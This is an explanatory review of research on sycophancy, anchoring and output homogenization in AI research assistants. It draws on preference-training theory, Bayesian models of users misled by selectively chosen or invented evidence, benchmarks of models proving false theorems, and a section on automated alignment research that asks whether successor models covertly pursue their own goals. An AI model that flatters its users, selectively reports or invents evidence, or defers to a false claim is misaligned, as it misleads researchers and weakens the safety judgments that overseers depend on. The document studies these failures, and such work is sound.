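# Do AI research assistants amplify or challenge the framings of the people who direct them?

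## Framing, anchoring, sycophancy and homogenization explained

AI research assistants are language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. Researchers use them to search literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, interpret results and review drafts. The person in charge usually supplies the question and judges the answer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes this division of labour as an emerging way of doing science and lists convergent thinking among its risks. If such assistants come to do much of the world's research, they could either strengthen or expose the assumptions their directors start with.

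Suppose a researcher believes that language models answer more honestly when they first reason in writing, and asks an assistant to develop this hypothesis, test it and review the result. The belief can influence every step. The assistant may list reasons why written reasoning should help and leave out rival explanations, such as graders judging long answers to be more honest. When it designs the test, it must choose a measure of honesty, and a questionnaire on which reasoning models already do well would favour the belief before any data exist. When it decides which runs to discard as faulty, it may scrutinise those that contradict the hypothesis more than those that fit. The researcher may then mention having written the draft when asking for a review. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that AI assistants of the time gave warmer feedback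 on a text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz directed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in high-energy theory. Schwartz had looked for a problem with an established conceptual framework and a well-defined goal, so the framing was in place before the model started work. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the paper was finished in two weeks instead of the usual year, and that the model was "eager to please" through more than 110 drafts.

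### The terms

Framing is the choice of question, concepts, assumptions and measures of success that a piece of research starts from. It is broader than the hypothesis, so an assistant can contradict a researcher's hypothesis without questioning the framing. For example, it could report that written reasoning does not raise honesty scores without asking whether the questionnaire measures honesty.

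Anchoring occurs when a previously presented value or idea pulls a judgment towards it, whether or not it is informative. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants over what the evidence supports. An experimenter can separate the two by changing who the prompt says holds a hypothesis. If the assistant drifts towards the hypothesis just as far when it is attributed to a stranger, anchoring is enough to explain the drift. If the assistant drifts only when the user holds the hypothesis, the cause is sycophancy. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only in cases that call for correction, qualification or resistance.

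Homogenization means that outputs across different runs, models or users become more alike than those of independent people. It pulls outputs towards the view most common in the training data, which may contradict the user's, whereas anchoring and sycophancy pull them towards the user's own view. An assistant may therefore steer a researcher with an unusual theory back to the textbook position. When a researcher holds conventional opinions, all three effects pull in the same direction, so a study that recruits only such researchers cannot distinguish between them.

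### How training comes to reward agreement

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good responses. In preference training, people compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common variant, direct preference optimization, trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, usually get further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

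Human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as Sharma and colleagues argued early on. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it. On 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the error above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with explanations did much better, though on the hardest misconceptions they still scored below the endorsement 45% of the time. Optimizing against this reward model increased some forms of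 sycophancy and reduced others, and the language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effects can go both ways. In the idealized form of preference training, each possible response ends up with a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimization. Take a base model that endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time, and let every endorsement earn one unit more reward than every correction. At β = 1 the endorsement rate rises to 54%, and at β = 2 to 76%. If corrections earn the extra unit, the rate falls to 14% and then to about 5%. Optimization thus magnifies whichever tilt the reward already has. The shift is also largest where the base model is undecided and close to nil where it is confident, which is awkward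 for research, since open questions are the ones on which a model has least reason for confidence.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they then generated several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the rest. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

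The evidence that people prefer agreeable responses now looks weaker than it did in 2023. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded responses in three preference datasets for how far they agreed with the user. In the Anthropic data, which Sharma's team had also used, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreeing with the user was correct. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits a conjecture by Shapira's team that the bias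 is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

The Meta team also found that factors other than human ratings push models towards agreement. A small model trained against automated graders showed about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the graders' instructions stressed values such as supportiveness or social harmony than when the instructions played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question added 7 points on average across 14 models. A research assistant that keeps notes on its director's past papers and opinions works in much the same situation.

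### How training comes to reward typical answers

Raters also like familiar responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and attribute much of the sameness of model outputs to it. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, and used each response's probability under a base model to estimate how typical it was. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

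A small preference of this kind has a large effect after optimization. When several answers are equally good, the trained model gives each a probability proportional to its base probability raised to a power γ, which exceeds 1 whenever raters favour typical text. Suppose a base model proposes three equally good research ideas with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 3, these become 78%, 17% and 5%. The ideas are still equally good, but a researcher who asks once will probably see only the most common one.

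Preference training is only part of the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a copy from every stage. The version that learned to reason from the outputs of two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, and only 4% more in preference training. A version with broader training data lost 38% and 23% in the same two stages. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which are good to remove. But the version trained on two models' outputs also lost 78% on a set of prompts about contested values, where there is often no wrong answer to remove.

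Sameness is not inherent to language models either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared models with human survey respondents and programmers by measuring how often two independent answers to the same prompt matched or resembled each other. Three of four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as the survey respondents did, while some models varied more than people on programming problems. Enough fine-tuning on human answers brought both the repetitive and the overly varied models close to the human level of variety. To do the same for research ideas, a developer would need a large sample of what scientists propose. The resulting model would match the spread of opinion in the field, but it would also overlook whatever the whole field overlooks.

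### The plan to automate alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Several AI developers and researchers hope to hand a growing share of it to AI. The practical reason, according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is that there are more promising directions than people to pursue them. An automated alignment researcher is an agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments. In the essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines AI taking over the whole process, from proposing and criticizing ideas to running and interpreting experiments. In a sequel, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he proposes starting with work that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results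 to automate the rest safely.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a programme would run. Copies of the current AI system work with human researchers to study how to align its successor, and they finish by estimating the probability that the successor is covertly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next one. Some parts of the work are outcome-gradable, meaning that a proof check, a test or a score settles whether they succeeded. Others are fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree about what counts as success. The safety estimate depends on many fuzzy judgments, such as whether a result from a small test model applies to a far more capable one.

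This programme could entrench the framings of the people who start it, because humans would at first set the targets and directions and agents would fill them in. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval would concentrate the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Agents with the same weights and training data would also tend to err together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a new system safe and all assume the same theory of how models acquire their character. To use invented numbers, if the system is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each paper is twice as likely to appear if it is safe, ten independent papers lower the probability of danger to 0.1%. If there remains a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers therefore carry no information, the probability is about 5%. Nineteenth-century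 physicists widely accepted a light-carrying ether, and physics recovered from that shared error through experiment and relativity theory. In alignment, a developer might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system.

The case that automation would challenge human framings is equally serious. Researchers drop unpromising lines of work because their time is short, and a line can look unpromising only because it does not fit the prevailing view. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents able to run many cheap experiments could succeed in directions that people would have given up on. In theoretical physics, models have already found things that the researchers working with them missed. Anthropic (2026) describes a project on gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, in which the human authors had worked out a few cases by hand, but the expressions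 quickly grew longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and conjectured a short formula for every case, which a second setup of the model then proved. Even the models' pull towards common views could help, by showing what most of the literature holds to a director who has drifted into an idiosyncratic position.

Both successes had an external check, though. The physicists could verify the formula against known equations, and Anthropic deliberately chose an alignment problem with a single objective score. A good score can overturn a director's hypothesis, but it cannot show that the director chose the wrong thing to score. On that point, the argument that assistants entrench their directors' framings is stronger.

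### A baseline for amplification

People entrench their own framings even without AI, so an AI-assisted result that matches its director's opinion is weak evidence that the AI amplified that opinion. Here, amplification means that AI help makes results depend more on the director's starting view than human help or no help would. Researchers can test for it by giving people with opposed starting views the same evidence, some with AI and some without, and measuring whether those with AI end further apart. The table uses invented figures to show how this might turn out for a believer and a sceptic who rate a hypothesis from 0 to 100.

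| Condition | Believer's final rating | Sceptic's final rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| With AI: amplification | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| With AI: both move the same way | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| With AI: homogenization | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In all three cases, the believer ends up more convinced with AI than without it, so a study that included only believers would find amplification in all three, even though it occurred in only one. If the gap between the two people narrows, that doesn't prove their views are accurate, because both may have converged on the same mistake.

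*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which participants gave their views on gun control and then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to validate their views, instructed to disagree, or given neither instruction; there was also a control condition. The validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, and the disagreeing one made them less extreme by 2.28. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot with neither instruction produced no significant increase in extremity. If the researchers had tested only the validating chatbot, they might have attributed the effect of its instruction to chatbots in general.

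Gun control is a convenient topic for experiments because people with opposing views are easy to find. To test whether an assistant amplifies a framing, an experimenter needs people directing it who would choose different questions or measures of success, such as two researchers who disagree about what counts as an honest answer. If a whole field shares an assumption, there may be no such pair to recruit, and the experimenter would have to assign the opposing view.

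## Formal models of agreement and of correlated research effort

Researchers with opposed framings are hard to recruit, but the builder of a formal model can give a simulated researcher any starting belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly but whose assistant picks examples to fit the user's current beliefs. The user is not biased towards confirming evidence, so any error that develops comes from the assistant's choice of examples.

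### Why fitting examples mislead a rational user

The user starts with a set of hypotheses and assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h). The user then picks one, h*, with probability p(h*) and tells the assistant which one it is. An impartial assistant replies with an example from the real process, and after many examples the user's belief settles on the hypothesis that best matches that process. A sycophantic assistant instead draws its example from the cases that h* predicts. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the example under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one.

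A user is considering two rules about which cases are possible. The narrow rule allows 10 cases, and the broad rule allows those 10 plus 90 others. The broad rule is true, but the user thinks both equally likely and suggests the narrow one. The assistant then offers three examples from the 10. If the user treats the examples as random draws, each one multiplies the user's odds for the narrow rule by 10, because any particular one of the 10 cases has probability 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad rule. After three examples, the user's odds have gone from even to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the false rule.

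All three examples are genuine cases, but the user wrongly treats them as random draws. If the user knew that the assistant would choose from those 10 cases no matter which rule was true, each example would be equally likely under both rules and the odds would stay even. An impartial assistant, drawing at random from all 100 cases, would nearly always have shown the user that the narrow rule was false, because a single case outside the 10 refutes it and three random draws all fall among the 10 only once in 1,000 times.

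In the model of Batista and Griffiths, individual users grow more confident while the average belief of a group of users stays put. Averaged over the hypothesis that the user states and the example d that comes back, the new belief in h is

Σ_d [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] × [Σ_h* p(d | h*) × p(h*)].

The second bracket adds up the probabilities of all the ways the assistant could come to show d. Its total is p(d), which cancels the p(d) in the first bracket and leaves p(h), the belief before the conversation.

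The two-rule example shows this. Half of the users suggest the narrow rule and end up 99.9% sure of it. The other half suggest the broad rule, so the assistant draws from all 100 cases, and 999 in 1,000 of these users see an exception to the narrow rule and drop it. Average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 50%. The group is no closer to the truth, but its members, who started undecided, are now confident and split between the two rules.

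The cancellation works only if users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If they always state the one they think more likely, a group that starts 60% confident in the narrow rule will suggest only that rule, and its average belief will rise to almost 100%. Research directors usually pursue the hypothesis they favour, so for them the average result is probably too optimistic.

### The rule-discovery experiment

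Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, under one of five sets of instructions.

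| Condition | Instructions to the model | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Show even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Show sequences that break the participant's hypothesis but obey the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the participant's thinking; nothing about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Show sequences that fit both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule | 8.4% |
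| Default | Run the task; nothing about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

The default model had much the same effect on confidence as the model instructed to confirm. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on average in the default condition and by 9.5 points in the confirming condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and by 56.8 points in the random condition.

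Confirming and disconfirming sequences moved confidence in opposite directions, as the theory predicted, but the difference in discovery rates, 8.4% against 14.1%, could be due to chance. Random sequences did about twice as well as disconfirming ones, perhaps because a sequence that contradicts one hypothesis can still fit similar ones. For example, 2-8-14 refutes "numbers that increase by 2" but fits "even numbers in ascending order". Random sequences don't depend on the participant's guess, so they can also contradict assumptions that the participant never stated. A research assistant that only argues against its director's hypothesis may likewise leave similar hypotheses and unstated assumptions unchallenged.

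The random condition had the highest dropout, with 16.1% of participants giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. Counting that many additional participants as failures would still leave the discovery rate near 25%. A larger limitation is that nobody worked without AI. Wason's participants, who made up their own sequences, overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their current idea. People working alone might therefore have done no better than people using the default model, in which case the model would have reproduced a human habit without amplifying it.

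### Feedback between user and chatbot

Over a longer conversation, each reply changes what the user says next, which changes the next reply. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop for a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user says the claim is true or false, choosing each answer with probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 60%. With probability π, it reports whatever evidence best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user starts undecided and, in the basic version, assumes every report is an honest random pick.

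The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It was significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of the conversations. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, led users to this false certainty less often at every level.

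Barring the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not solve it. Arithmetic on the model's settings shows why. A fully sycophantic chatbot that must report true evidence can still support a false opinion unless both pieces of evidence available to it point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time. A user who voices the false opinion hears support for it in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% with an impartial chatbot. For an undecided user, who voices each opinion half the time, the two chatbots give the same mix of evidence overall. But once the user's belief in the falsehood passes about 71%, most reports favour it, and the user tends to drift further. Three misleading reports in a row can be enough to pass that point, since each multiplies the odds by 1.5 and together they take an undecided user to 77%.

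Knowing about the selection fully protected the user in the two-rule example. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user knew only that the chatbot might be sycophantic and had to infer how much. This knowledge made false certainty rarer at every level of π, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the chatbot agreed so regularly that users noticed and discounted what it told them. Users had more trouble with the chatbot that reported only true evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect statistically than invention. This suggests that a research director may find it harder to correct for an assistant that cites real papers and usually gives a balanced account than for an obvious flatterer.

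These simulations show that selective facts could lead even a rational person to a false conviction, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose plausible values for the strength of the evidence, the length of the conversations and the starting belief. A user who starts closer to the truth goes wrong less often. Real users also check other sources, and in some experiments AI advice has moderated people's choices.

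*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Agnew, 2026) fitted a model of mutual influence to real chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. The model explained the logs much better when influence ran both ways than when the human was the main driver. People had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbot, whereas the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages also had a strong and stable influence on its later ones, which tended to sustain delusions over long conversations. Because every log came from someone with delusional thinking, the study can't show how common these feedback loops are. It does suggest that research agents could reinforce their own earlier conclusions as these accumulate over long projects.

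### The effective number of researchers

The discussion so far has been about one user and one assistant. A laboratory might instead run a thousand assistants on a question and treat their agreement as strong evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the assistants make the same mistakes.

Let each of N assistants produce an estimate whose error has variance σ², and let the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of the N estimates then has variance

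(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of estimates. The correlated group is therefore as precise as a smaller independent group of size

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, a thousand assistants have an effective number of 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Assistants | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
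|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. The same limit applies to votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) includes a proof that, if the correlation between agents is positive and does not shrink toward zero as agents are added, the share of agents that answer correctly keeps varying from question to question however many vote. If each agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation ρ is 0.1, that share has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points even with an unlimited number of agents.

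The formula assumes that all estimates are equally precise, that every pair has the same correlation and that the group takes a plain average. It also covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every assistant overrates the honesty of every model by the same amount, the error does not affect ρ and remains after averaging.

Measured correlations between models are well above 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason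 step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. On three datasets, panels of people were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent judges as the models were. But Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing labels at random from a large pool of annotators, and scientists who trained in the same school may well share more errors.

More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent models. A group of eleven that included weaker open models was equivalent to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote was still right slightly less often, at 91.5% against 93.3%, because this effective number measures independence,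 not accuracy. Calculating the correlation also requires questions with accepted answers. Questions of framing have none, so the correlation between models' framing errors, which matters most for this subject, is unknown.

Assistants that work for the same director probably share more errors than assistants that work for different ones, so correlations are unlikely to be equal. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the variance in each assistant's error comes from its director's framing, 10% from the model that all the assistants run on, and 70% from chance. A thousand assistants under one director then count as about 3.3 independent ones. Divided equally among ten directors who err independently, they count as about 8.3. Adding assistants reduces only the part due to chance, and adding directors cannot raise the effective number above 10 while everyone uses the same model. Amplification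 increases the director's share of the error, so a laboratory would need more independent directors to counter it. Homogenization increases the model's share, which would require more independent models.

### Communities that settle too early

Researchers who start out independent can converge on the same error by learning from one another. Zollman (2007) studied this with a model from economics that can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors do not know whether the new drug's rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they currently prefer to 1,000 patients, then uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs based on their own results and those of their contacts.

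Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If a run of bad luck persuades them all to return to the old drug, no further evidence can correct the mistake. When all doctors see all results, one misleading run can persuade the whole group to switch back at once. In a ring, where each doctor sees the results of only two others, somebody is more likely to keep testing the new drug long enough to show that it is better. In the simulations, less connected groups took longer to agree but were right more often.

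Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and convinced most of the field that acid caused ulcers. But the stain Palmer used shows the relevant bacterium poorly. The bacterial explanation was correct, but few researchers seriously pursued it again until the late 1970s. The mistake was in the choice of measure, which is part of the framing, and it spread because the study was large, careful and widely read.

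*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the drug model with a much wider range of settings and found that limited sharing helps only on hard problems. With ten doctors, the benefit shrank to less than two percentage points when the better drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups and larger batches of patients also weakened it. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring found it in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Limited sharing never made groups less accurate in this model, but its main effect was to slow them down.

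Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that such models provide "how-potentially" stories, which describe something that might happen in a real community and is worth looking for. They also think there are better remedies than withholding results, such as having researchers keep testing the less popular theory, or setting stricter standards for how much data a conclusion needs. In a more recent review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the value of diversity depends on the difficulty of the problem. Several laboratory experiments have found that limiting information can sometimes help groups search for solutions, but many of the models' predictions for whole communities remain untested. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that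 works.

Early consensus could be a problem even for a large population of AI researchers with plenty of data, because copies of one language model would start with much more similar beliefs than the doctors in the drug model, who each get a separate random starting belief. Ten doctors with independent starting beliefs all begin by rejecting the new drug in only one run out of 1,024. If ten copies share a single random starting belief, they all reject it in half of the runs, and then nobody ever tests it. Using a thousand copies or changing who sees whose results doesn't make this less likely.

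Sycophancy could help here, because if each assistant adopts its director's beliefs, the differences between directors survive and some group keeps testing the unpopular drug. Zollman lists strong initial opinions and confirmation bias among the traits that can preserve useful diversity in a community, though they also slow agreement and sometimes cause lasting polarization. An assistant that misleads its own director may therefore do less harm to a field than one that steers every director towards the same view. But this benefit depends on the directors disagreeing about the right things. In the drug model, both drugs are known options from the start and everyone agrees on what counts as a cure. If all the directors overlook the same option or trust the same faulty stain, there is no disagreement about it for their assistants to preserve.

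## Tests of whether models defer to a suggested answer or hypothesis

Chandra and colleagues built the chatbot in their simulations to favour the user's opinion. To measure how far real language models do this, experimenters ask a model the same question several times and change only the accompanying suggestion. A model may accept a false premise, give up a correct answer when the user disagrees, or look only for evidence that fits a hypothesis. Each behaviour needs its own test, because a model can show one without the others. The simplest suggestion is an irrelevant number, which involves no user opinion.

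### Numerical anchors

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who had first seen 10 gave a median answer of 25%, and those who had seen 65 gave 45%. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put similar questions to six small open models. A typical prompt said a spinner had stopped at 10 or 65, asked whether the share of Asian countries in the UN was higher or lower than that, and then asked for an estimate. Because the number comes from a spinner, a shift towards it is anchoring, not sycophancy.

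A single written answer may not show such a shift, so for each prompt Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability that the model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. He rescaled these probabilities to sum to one and averaged the answers, weighted by probability. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the answers 20%, 30% and 40% after the low number, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after the high number. Its most likely answer is 30% both times, but its average answer rises from 29% to 31%.

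The averages mostly rose with the higher number. The median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, although the human figure comes from a single question and the two are not strictly comparable. The models, which range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, are old and had no preference training, so anchoring can arise without the rewards for agreement that encourage sycophancy.

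Newer models also show anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four developers on 30 management scenarios covering six human biases, with 12,350 calls in total. Each scenario had two versions with the same relevant information, and the model answered by choosing a point on a scale. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, as a fraction of the scale, and is positive when the answers shift in the direction typical of people. The score for anchoring was +0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and it was positive for all seven models.

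No other bias clearly shifted answers in the same direction as in people. Describing the same options as gains or as losses (the framing effect) shifted answers by −0.336, the opposite direction from people. A model with such a score is still influenced by irrelevant wording, so an auditor who looked only for the human pattern would miss the problem. With five scenarios per bias, the results for the remaining four biases were too uncertain to establish a direction.

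Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on bias than comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Kraishan also tested reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), but these had little effect on some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 tokens on average at the highest limit, GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit, and two open models often exceeded the lowest limit. Within the ranges the models used, none became reliably less biased as it reasoned longer. This is weak evidence about research agents that reason for much longer. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

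### False theorems and contradictory problems

A user who asks for a proof of a theorem implies that it is true. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 plausible but false statements, which a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined. One problem originally asked for the difference between two areas, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40. A response counted as sycophantic if it offered a proof of the false statement. Of the eleven models tested, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic responses, at 28.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.1%.

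Some of these failures may reflect weak mathematical ability. To check, Petrov and colleagues split the proof problems by whether each model could solve the original version. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 20.8% of the problems it could solve and 47.2% of those it could not. The lower figure is the better estimate of deference, because GPT-5 had shown it could handle the mathematics in those problems, while the higher figure also reflects inability.

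Petrov and colleagues also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the true opposite of each false statement. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, so the direction of its argument depended almost entirely on the request. The researchers take this as clear evidence of sycophancy, but a model that carries out instructions without checking them would behave the same way, even if it had no tendency to favour what users believe. The distinction matters to a research director mainly when choosing a remedy, since an instruction to check the claim should help an uncritical model more than a sycophantic one.

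Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 in the prompt to validate the problem before solving it lowered its rate by 34.4 percentage points, to about 36%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on examples of good behaviour reduced its rate only slightly, from 55.5% to 50.9%. Researchers have also tried rephrasing the claim as a question.

Models can also defer to their own earlier text. Petrov and colleagues edited conversations so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, then asked it to prove the theorem. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were largely unaffected, but the weaker models produced false proofs up to 15.6 points more often than when the user supplied the theorem. This is a risk for agents that generate a hypothesis and then test it. The result also fits Agnew's finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

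*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* uses synthetic word problems that contradict themselves, whereas *BrokenMath*'s altered theorems are false but make sense. The correct response to these word problems is to point out the contradiction. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36.03% of them by going along with the contradiction. Excluding problems beyond its competence raises the figure to 70.24%. If both percentages count the same failures, about half of the problems were within its competence. Further preference training increased sycophantic failures, while adjusting the model's internal activations during inference reduced them.

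### Whether newer models defer less

The best models have become much better at handling false mathematical claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to try to prove false claims drawn from research papers. When the team introduced it in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have succeeded. GPT-6 Astra now does so well on the March version that it is no longer a useful test. The August version uses only claims that a new paper has refuted, such as disproved conjectures, and none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. If the responses were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of such claims of up to about 2%.

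GPT-5's 28.5% on *BrokenMath* and the zero here are not directly comparable, because "try to prove" makes it easier to admit failure than "show that", and the newer models could run calculations on a computer. Not all recent models do as well. A response earns three points for identifying the claim as false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the claim, one for silently changing it and none for claiming a proof, so a model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%.

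| Model | Score on BrokenArXiv, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% |
| Always admitting failure | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% |

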